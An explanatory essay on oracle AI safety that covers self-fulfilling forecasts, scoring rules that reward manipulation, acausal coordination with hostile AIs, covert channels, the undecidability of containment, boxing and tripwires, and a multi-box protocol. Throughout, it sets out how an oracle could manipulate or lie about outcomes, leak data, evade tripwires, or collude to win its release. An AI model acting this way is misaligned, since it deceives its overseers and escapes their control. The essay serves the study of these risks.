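A newspaper asks an oracle for the probability of a run on a certain bank next month, in which many depositors would try to withdraw their money at once. Depositors will read the forecast in the newspaper. If it is 30 per cent, most will stay calm and the chance of a run will be 30 per cent. If it is 95 per cent, many will rush to the bank and the chance will be 95 per cent. No other forecast would be accurate once published, so the newspaper's rule of allowing only accurate forecasts permits both.

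The newspaper scores the oracle with the quadratic rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the forecast is $p$ and the chance of a run really is $p$, the error is $1-p$ when the run happens and $p$ when it does not. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This comes to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the lower forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the higher one. An oracle that maximises its score therefore publishes 95 per cent.

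The forecast is accurate and the oracle has obeyed its instructions, but its choice has made a run 65 percentage points more likely. The oracle could make this choice without any hostility toward the bank, because it scores better when events are easier to predict, and an almost certain run is easier to predict than one that might go either way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* takes this reasoning to its extreme and warns that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence.

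### Questions whose best answer survives publication

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle faces this problem because people always read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it questions that are *top answer preserving*, which means that publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. To define this, they add a blank answer, $\emptyset$, to the list $L$. If $o$ is what the oracle prints and $R(o')$ is the reward for answer $o'$, the condition is

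$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o') \mid o = \emptyset\big) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\big).$$

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle printed nothing. The right side is the answer that scores best when people see what it prints.

A question about an earthquake passes because forecasts don't affect earthquakes. A question about shares may pass or fail. Suppose the staff ask whether company C's or company D's shares will rise more, and that without any forecast C's would rise by 12 per cent and D's by 10 per cent. If being named adds one percentage point, naming D would bring its rise only to 11 per cent, so C is still the only right answer. If being named adds five points, naming D would bring its rise to 15 per cent, ahead of C. The question then fails, because either answer would turn out to be right if it were given.

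Some questions fail because giving the answer makes it false. If an oracle tells every driver in a city which road will be quietest, that road will fill up. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, as in the bank example.

The staff can apply this test only if they can predict how people will react to each answer, which may be as hard as the original question. An answer that passes the test can still do harm. Naming C might draw investment away from D and put it out of business. The test also doesn't help with the chemists, because the same twenty names are equally good whether or not anyone publishes one.

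### Can a scoring rule make the oracle honest?

Economists have for decades studied forecasts that affect their own outcomes. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave machine learning a general framework for them, called *performative prediction*. In this framework, a *performatively optimal* forecast is the one that scores best once its own influence is counted. A *performatively stable* forecast is the best response to the situation it creates, so a forecaster who saw the results would have no reason to change it. Under a proper scoring rule, stable forecasts are the ones that prove accurate after publication.

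*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually not an accurate one. Suppose an oracle is penalised by squared error, and an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the oracle publishes a forecast of 80 per cent. Every ten points added to the forecast raise the real chance by two points. The honest forecast of 80 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.16. If the oracle publishes 90 per cent instead, the real chance rises to 82 per cent and the expected penalty falls to 0.154. The oracle gains by exaggerating because the exaggeration makes the event slightly more predictable.

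Oesterheld and colleagues have their own example of a bank run, in which a forecast of $p$ produces a run with probability

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are accurate. The quadratic rule gives these expected penalties:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
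| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The oracle scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which is false but makes a run very likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth scoring rules and a broad range of possible reactions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except perhaps where it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes each, they often found errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent.

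For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they want, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rule has to reward accuracy vastly more for some forecasts than for others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy when the forecast is near two thirds, and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designers want.

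Even under the special rule, the oracle favours either the highest or the lowest accurate forecast, depending on how the designers set it up. They could have it favour the lowest chance of a bank run, but they would have to know in advance whether a high or low forecast was better. That is obvious for a bank run but much less so for a forecast of who will win an election.

Another approach is to stop the oracle from considering its own influence when it chooses a forecast. The designers can publish a forecast, observe what happens, and train the system to match those results as if they were fixed. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a stable forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a first forecast of 50 per cent produces a 47.6 per cent chance of a run. Publishing 47.6 per cent then produces a 44.6 per cent chance, and the figures keep falling towards 10 per cent.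 If the designers start at 70 per cent, the figures rise towards 90 per cent instead. Whether a run becomes likely therefore depends on the designers' starting forecast, even though the oracle is not trying to cause a run in either case.

Heitzig argues that the danger comes from letting the oracle choose between self-consistent forecasts, and proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. Whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting probability must still fall within it. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. Suppose the newspaper's bank has a 40 per cent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, and that repeated forecasts starting from there would settle at 30 per cent. If depositors react smoothly, and never react more strongly to a range than to the numbers in it, the oracle reports the interval from 30 to 40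 per cent.

This leaves out 95 per cent, even though that forecast would also be accurate. Heitzig offers another rule that includes every self-consistent forecast, which would give a range of at least 30 to 95 per cent. That is more even-handed but gives depositors much less information. The designers have to choose between the rules, but they can do so openly and before anyone asks about a particular bank.

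### Setting two forecasters against each other

When only one person or organisation will act on the forecast, they can ask the oracle what would happen under each possible action and then choose. Each forecast then already takes the action into account, which seems to avoid the problem, but the oracle can still lie about the results of actions it doesn't want people to take.

Suppose a foundation is choosing between Project A, which has a 50 per cent chance of success, and Project B, which has a 25 per cent chance. It will fund whichever project the oracle says is more likely to succeed, and will score only the forecast for that project. Under the logarithmic rule it uses, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the oracle gave to the actual outcome. If the oracle is honest about both projects, the foundation funds A and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If the oracle instead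 claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the foundation funds B, and the oracle's accurate forecast for B earns it a higher expected score of −0.56. The foundation doesn't discover that the forecast for A was false, because A is never tried.

These figures come from an example by Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this problem for a single forecaster. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that using two forecasters can fix it. Each one's reward is its own score minus the other's, so neither gains from making the world more predictable, because that helps the other just as much.

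The foundation takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each project. If one oracle says that A has a 20 per cent chance and the other truthfully says 50 per cent, the foundation funds A. The liar's expected score is −0.92, about 0.22 below its rival's −0.69. If an oracle exaggerates B's chances to get it funded, its rival can beat it by forecasting B accurately. Hudson proves that whenever neither oracle can do better by changing only its own forecasts, the foundation funds the best project and both forecasts for it are accurate. In small experiments, training on this reward improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that the models had already learned.

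The main proof suits a foundation with one decision to make better than a bank with thousands of depositors who each react in their own way. It also assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities and care only about these rewards. If both claimed that A had a 20 per cent chance, neither would lose relative to the other. Each could improve its score by telling the truth, but might not want to if both expected to gain more in some other way from the foundation funding B.

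### Answers that lead to the next question

The foundation's prototype battery keeps failing. The evidence points equally to the electrode and the electrolyte, so the staff ask the oracle which to investigate. Either answer is reasonable. Whichever one it gives, the staff will ask roughly fifty follow-up questions about that part of the battery.

A far-sighted oracle, like the one that recommended a weaker company's shares, would choose the part on which it expected to answer more questions correctly. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle trying to minimise its total errors would instead prefer people to stop asking questions. It might choose the answer more likely to make the staff give up.

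An oracle can also use its answers to later questions to make an earlier forecast come true. Suppose it predicts in January that a bank will fail by December, and in March a government asks it whether to lend the bank money. Advising against the loan would make the failure more likely. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes an oracle whose goal is to make the best forecast at the time from one whose goal is for its forecast to prove right in the end. Only the second would give bad advice about the loan to make its forecast come true. Historical training data can't distinguish them, because the system never had a chance to affect those outcomes.

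A myopic oracle has no reason to steer the foundation towards easy questions, but its answer still determines what the staff work on next. If the answer leads them to the wrong part, they may lose a year. They can reduce the answer's influence by writing the follow-up questions for both parts in advance and asking all of them.

### Could AI systems cooperate without communicating?

In the imagined argument about the provability oracle, Bob distrusts an AI's choice between two policies for dealing with dangerous AI. Alice thinks the AI can't make a deal with a hostile AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas people can keep their promises to it. Bob replies that AI systems can coordinate without talking to each other, so the answer could be steering the world towards a hostile AI.

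The argument for Bob's view begins with an oracle that can predict roughly what kind of AI each policy would allow. Under one policy, a hostile AI takes over and can give the oracle whatever the oracle wants. That AI can examine the record of the oracle's answer and work out the reason for it. If the AI rewards only oracles that helped it on purpose, and the oracle foresees this, the oracle has a reason to recommend that policy. The oracle and the AI never exchange a message, because each works out what the other would do.

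Bob says there is proof that such coordination is possible, and some mathematical results fit his description. If two programs can read each other's code, and each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will, then both cooperate, even in a game where each would normally do better by betraying the other. But those programs have each other's code and follow a rule designed for the purpose, while a boxed oracle would have to infer the reasoning of a machine that nobody has built.

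The deal also requires the future AI to reward the oracle for help it has already received. By then, the future AI would lose nothing by refusing, unless it reasons that it got the help because it is the sort of AI that rewards helpers. The oracle must care about a reward that might arrive years after its answer, and it must expect more from a hostile AI than from people who have promised to treat it well. Each of these steps is uncertain, and an ordinary system might fail at all of them. But a superintelligence might predict other minds much better than people can, so its users can't safely assume that it would fail.

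Coordination gives the oracle a motive to choose the worse policy but doesn't make that policy worse, so the limit for a two-item list still holds. People who could accept either policy would not need to settle the dispute, but someone choosing between policies for surviving dangerous AI probably finds at least one of them unacceptable.

Coordination also weakens the common safeguard of asking two systems and trusting the answer if they agree. Two copies of one system will tend to agree whether or not they are honest.

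### Ignoring effects and ignoring evidence

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that whether myopia rules out such deals depends on how the oracle reasons about copies of itself.

Suppose ten copies each make one forecast in the same week, and someone scores all ten a year later. Each copy can distort its forecast slightly, which lowers its own score by 0.1 points but makes the year's events more predictable, raising each of the other nine scores by 0.05. A copy that counts only the effects of its own forecast expects to lose 0.1, so it forecasts honestly. But the copies run the same program, so if one distorts its forecast, that is strong evidence that the others do too. A copy that takes this evidence into account expects to lose 0.1 and gain 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, so it distorts its forecast, even though its only goal is its own score on one question.

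An oracle can therefore avoid one of these dangers and still pose the other. If it considers what its answer causes but not what the answer reveals about other systems, it will not join the ten copies' scheme, but it will publish the 95 per cent forecast for the bank. An oracle that considers only what its answer reveals may join the scheme. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores both when choosing its answer.

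A consequence-blind oracle still has to forecast the chance of a run on the bank. One suggestion is for it to predict what would happen if people read a forecast from a much simpler oracle instead of its own. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, if the simple oracle always forecasts 50 per cent, the real one calculates that a run would then have a 47.6 per cent chance and publishes that figure. This makes the actual chance 44.6 per cent, so the forecast is wrong by three points, but the oracle had no choice to make. Whoever picks the simple oracle still has some influence, because if it always forecast 70 per cent, the published forecast would be 71.8 per cent and a run would be much more likely.

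Nobody knows how to train a system to be consequence-blind, and historical data again can't distinguish such a system from one that considers its influence. If training favours simpler methods, it may produce a system that only reports its estimates, because that takes less computation than also calculating which report would score best. But even this honest oracle would have to settle on 30 or 95 per cent for the bank, and its designers might not know how it did so.

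### Can Scientist AI make a predictor indifferent?

LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build such a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed it in 2025 as a system that explains and predicts the world without having goals in it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" and describe in detail how people would train and use it.

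The training data separate facts from claims. If a newspaper reports that a bank is in trouble, the data record that the newspaper said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the report is true. Most language models learn to continue human writing, which can mean imitating the writers' aims as well as their style. This predictor would instead treat what people say as evidence to explain. Its target is the probability that follows from that evidence and some initial assumptions.

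The effects of its published forecasts never count in training, but it may still predict them. For the bank, the predictor answers questions of the form "What is the chance of a run if we publish 30 per cent?" A forecast $q$ is consistent if

$$q = Q\big(\text{run} \mid \operatorname{do}(\text{publish } q)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate and "do" means that someone sets the published figure from outside. The predictor should therefore not treat the figure as a clue to what had already happened before publication. Both 30 and 95 per cent satisfy the equation.

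A separate program, the *scaffold*, chooses between the forecasts instead of the predictor. It uses written criteria that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. In this case it would publish 30 per cent. If no forecast were consistent, it could publish one that was close to consistent.

The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which blocks an answer if publishing it would make harm too much more likely than publishing nothing. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With no forecast, the chance of a run is 40 per cent, or −0.41 in log-odds. Publishing a forecast of 95 per cent would raise this by 3.35, and publishing one of 30 per cent would lower it by 0.44. A guardrail with any threshold between 0 and 3 would block the first and allow the second. But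 a newspaper that announced it was withholding a forecast about a bank might also start a run, so the predictor would have to consider how people would react to a withheld forecast too.

This design still allows influence by selection, but it moves the choice out of a neural network that nobody fully understands and into a rule that people can read and debate. That is an improvement, especially when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. But if two forecasts would each help a different candidate win an election, people would disagree about which one was less harmful. Heitzig proposes his set of probabilities for this step because his rule needs no judgement about which outcome is better.

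The ban on rewarding consequences is also easier to enforce inside a training program than outside it. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to. If customers keep buying the most accurate forecasts, companies whose systems make events more predictable will do better than those whose systems don't. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release, but they can't stop customers from choosing forecasts by accuracy.

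So far the design is mostly a set of requirements. Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished method for separating facts from claims, and their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, in which independent checks and operational controls would back up the predictor's warnings.

The argument also covers only one predictor at a time. If two newspapers each used a Scientist AI to forecast the same bank run, each predictor would have to account for the other's forecast. If each expected the other to publish 95 per cent, that forecast might be accurate for both, and neither newspaper could prevent the run by changing only its own forecast. Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work.

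## Can anyone prove that a box will hold?

Any limit calculated for what a machine can do through a short answer assumes a complete list of its channels. The foundation's staff count the letter, fix the hour at which it appears, and work out what an adversary could do with the two remaining messages. If the machine has a channel they haven't noticed, their figure is too low, and they can't tell this from the calculation.

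### Leaks that nobody designed

Computer scientists studied this problem long before they applied it to superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the program's owner might want a copy. The *confinement problem* is to run the program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the customer.

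Some leaks are easy to foresee. The program could keep the data until its owner next uses it, or save them in a file the owner can open. But the owner also has to receive a bill, and the program could encode data in the amount. If the amount can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, it can carry ten bits. The program could also vary its use of the computer, and another program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind *covert channels* because nobody intended them to carry information.

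Lampson pointed out that if the program has any effect on the computer, however small, a suitable code can get a message through reliably. Suppose a listener tries to read one bit per second and is right 51 per cent of the time. Each attempt carries only about 0.0003 bits, but ten bits could get through in under ten hours. A year-long episode, like the one for picking shares, could leak about 9,000 bits.

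Lampson's remedies resemble the ones in the oracle designs. The confined program must keep no memory between runs and may call only programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. For bills and covert channels he proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program until its effect on the machine matches a pattern chosen in advance. The release device that always shows the oracle's letter at noon masks response time in the same way.

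But people can mask only the channels they know about, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Masking can also take a lot of resources, so he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might instead limit how much information the covert channels carry. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded in his 1975 reply that closing covert channels seemed to make a system unreasonably slow.

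An oracle is in a weaker position than Lampson's program because it has no accomplice outside who knows the code. An engineer who hears a fan speed up is unlikely to decode a message from it. Still, an unlisted channel can let out more information than the limit on a short answer allows, just as a varying delay can. The staff can tolerate a few leaked bits, but to estimate how many there are, they have to guess at the channels they have missed.

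### A harm detector would solve the halting problem

The staff could instead examine the program itself and try to prove that running it will do no harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can do this for every program.

They start from the *halting problem*. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell which. Roughly, if such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The program would run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop otherwise, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

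Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would solve this problem too:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can examine any program and its input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$ for which you want to know whether $T$ stops. Running $T$ is harmless, because it only calculates and has no contact with the outside world.
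3. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ stops, does something certain to harm people.
4. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if $T$ stops. If $T$ runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and is harmless.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its verdict also reveals whether $T$ stops:

$$\text{Harm}\big(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)\big) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I.$$

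Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that no algorithm can, so Harm can't exist. The argument doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm, because Harm only takes its code as input.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They call a machine *containable* if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Since no procedure can make that prediction in every case, they conclude that containment is incomputable.

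Five years earlier, in a preprint also called *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claimed that containment was impossible in principle. In the journal version, they limit the claim to "total containment" and add that approximate methods might bring the error rate as close to zero as people like, but never to zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but the foundation has only one box. For one program with one input, a correct procedure must exist, because the answer is either "harmful" or "harmless" and a procedure can simply print the right one. The staff still have to find out which answer is right, and Turing's proof doesn't show that this is impossible.

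Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to show how hard this can be. These are tiny programs that write as many marks as possible for their size on a blank tape before stopping, and no general procedure can recognise them at every size. When the paper appeared, the best program known with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody had ruled out every rival, because about 40 programs seemed to run for ever but had not been proved to. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, published a computer-checked proof that no five-state program runs longer and then stops. This settled the five-state case, although the general problem remains undecidable.

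A checker can also reject any program it can't confirm is safe. If harm is easy to recognise when it happens, the checker could simulate each program for a million steps, approve it if it finishes harmlessly, and reject it otherwise. It would reject every version of HaltHarm, including the harmless ones in which $T$ never stops. This checker never approves a dangerous program, yet it doesn't contradict the theorem, because "containable" also requires letting harmless programs run. The unavoidable errors can therefore all be false alarms. But a checker that couldn't follow a superintelligence's reasoning might reject every superintelligence, and the foundation would then never switch its machine on.

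Limiting an AI's outputs removes the need to predict its behavior. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can check every possible AI for a desired property, but they argue that people can build AIs that are guaranteed by construction to have it. In one of their designs, a program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one already known to be acceptable. This works for any model that is certain to finish, which a time limit can ensure.

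The foundation's release device is a very simple filter of this kind. Even if HaltHarm were running inside the box, the operator would still see A or B. The proof assumes that HaltHarm can always take a harmful action, but the box is supposed to remove every action except choosing a letter. If the staff can accept the consequences of either letter, they don't have to predict which one will appear.

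Melo and colleagues warn that such a guarantee covers only one output at a time. An agent that acts, sees the result and acts again may never stop, and its outputs may be acceptable individually but unacceptable in combination. They propose forcing the system into a fixed final state after a set number of steps. A one-question oracle avoids this loop unless staff keep asking it questions.

Testing an AI on every possible input is impractical, so it can't replace a filter. Testers could try them all in principle if the input has a fixed length and the AI always finishes running, but a 2,000-character project description would require $2^{16{,}000}$ runs.

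Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but object that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and information about the whole world. That is a good argument against restricting what the AI can compute, but a weaker one against restricting its output, because the program that produces the letter can be arbitrarily complicated. Restricting the output does make the AI less useful, though, since one letter can't describe a vaccine.

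In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses the theorem to help argue that containment is "fundamentally unsolvable". But Haider means complete control, which includes fully predicting what the AI will do. A safeguard can work without such predictions, just as an electrical fuse protects a house without anyone predicting which appliance will fail. Haider also recommends imperfect safeguards that keep the risk manageable, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the title suggests.

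I think the harder problem lies outside computability theory. A filter needs a rule for which outputs are acceptable, and Melo and colleagues regard writing that rule as the main practical difficulty. To decide whether B is acceptable, the foundation has to know what Project B's software might do in three years, which it can't learn from a proof about the oracle. And a proof that the release program prints only A or B applies only to the code, so it doesn't cover the power supply or somebody who plugs in a second cable.

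### Engineering without a proof

Engineers therefore have to work with barriers that might fail. Yampolskiy graded kinds of communication by how much information they share, and asked which questions were safe to put to a confined AI. Babcock and colleagues also credit him with a protocol meant to prevent hidden messages. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his view that an AI should "never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances". In a later essay for IAI, he still thought long-term secure confinement was unlikely.

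Babcock and colleagues have a different use in mind. They want containers for testing AI systems while developers fix their faults, and they hope that a finished system with the right aims would not need one. Their guidelines set three levels of containment according to what developers will put up with:

| Level | Examples | Likely users |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes | Teams that don't expect a breakthrough |
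| Medium | No memory of researchers between runs, outside supervisors tested by drills, specialised hardware | Teams that may have a human-level system |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers, encrypted computation, a very inaccessible data centre | Anyone confining a superintelligence |

They had little confidence in existing sandboxing and virtualisation products, because every major one they examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. Disconnecting the computer from the internet doesn't solve this, because an AI might still tamper with the tests, the monitoring systems or its own hardware.

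Babcock and colleagues propose combining different kinds of barrier, so that an AI has to break through the inner one before it can probe the next. Suppose each of three barriers has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if all three depend on a single graphics driver, and that driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw, the risk is about one in a thousand, however good the rest is. Babcock and colleagues worry about graphics drivers in particular, because these are complicated, have extensive privileges and control hardware that AI needs.

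The guidelines also recommend *tripwires*, which shut the system down when they detect something suspicious. A technical tripwire might detect that a program has changed its own code. A semantic one would look for a plan to deceive the developers, which requires a detailed understanding of how that AI represents its plans. The AI shouldn't be able to read either kind, or it could look for ways around them. A detailed alarm report could expose staff to the AI's messages, as reviewers are, so the guidelines suggest that some details may need censoring. Too many false alarms might also lead staff to switch the tripwires off.

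Only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so developers can screen and train them, although the AI may try to trick them in extremely clever ways. Cleaners and electricians are also a risk, because someone who doesn't know what a cable does could be talked into plugging it in.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI did so in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anthropic in a statement that Anadolu Agency reported in July. The models were agents with software tools, so these cases are evidence about isolation, not about single-question interfaces.

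### Can boxed systems check one another?

The 2025 proposal *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* removes people from the process. Several very different superintelligences sit in separate boxes and modify themselves until they can prove that their aims match people's. They judge one another's proofs and requests for modification, and report any hidden messages they find. None of them can talk to people or see another's verdicts. A system earns a good reputation by judging correctly. It is released if it has a good reputation and several other reputable systems accept its proof.

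The proposal compares this to a professor whose students say that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Honest students agree without coordinating, while liars have to guess. Similarly, the protocol finds the largest set of systems that usually agree with one another, called the *consistent group*, and treats that group's majority verdict as the truth.

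If two honest systems each make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of verdicts. The proposal assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. With ten systems, 300 verdicts, and an allowance of 15 percentage points for luck in each pair's rate of agreement, the chance of picking out the wrong group is at most

$$2\binom{10}{2} e^{-2 \times 300 \times 0.15^2} \approx 0.00012,$$

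or about one in 8,000.

Almost everything depends on that assumption about dishonest pairs, and it looks wrong. If six of the ten systems approve everything, they always agree without communicating, outnumber the four honest ones and become the consistent group. A cleverer system could judge 299 items honestly and lie only about the proof that would free a dangerous system. It would agree with the honest systems nearly as often as they agree with each other. Several systems could lie about the same proof without coordinating, because they can all see which one matters.

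The rule on hidden messages has a similar gap. The proposal calls for destroying any system caught sending one, on the reasoning that if no one detects a message, no one has received it. But the intended reader could understand the message and not report it.

Keeping people out protects them from persuasion while the boxes stay shut. But if the protocol works as planned, it ends by releasing a superintelligence, and its answers are no longer limited after that.
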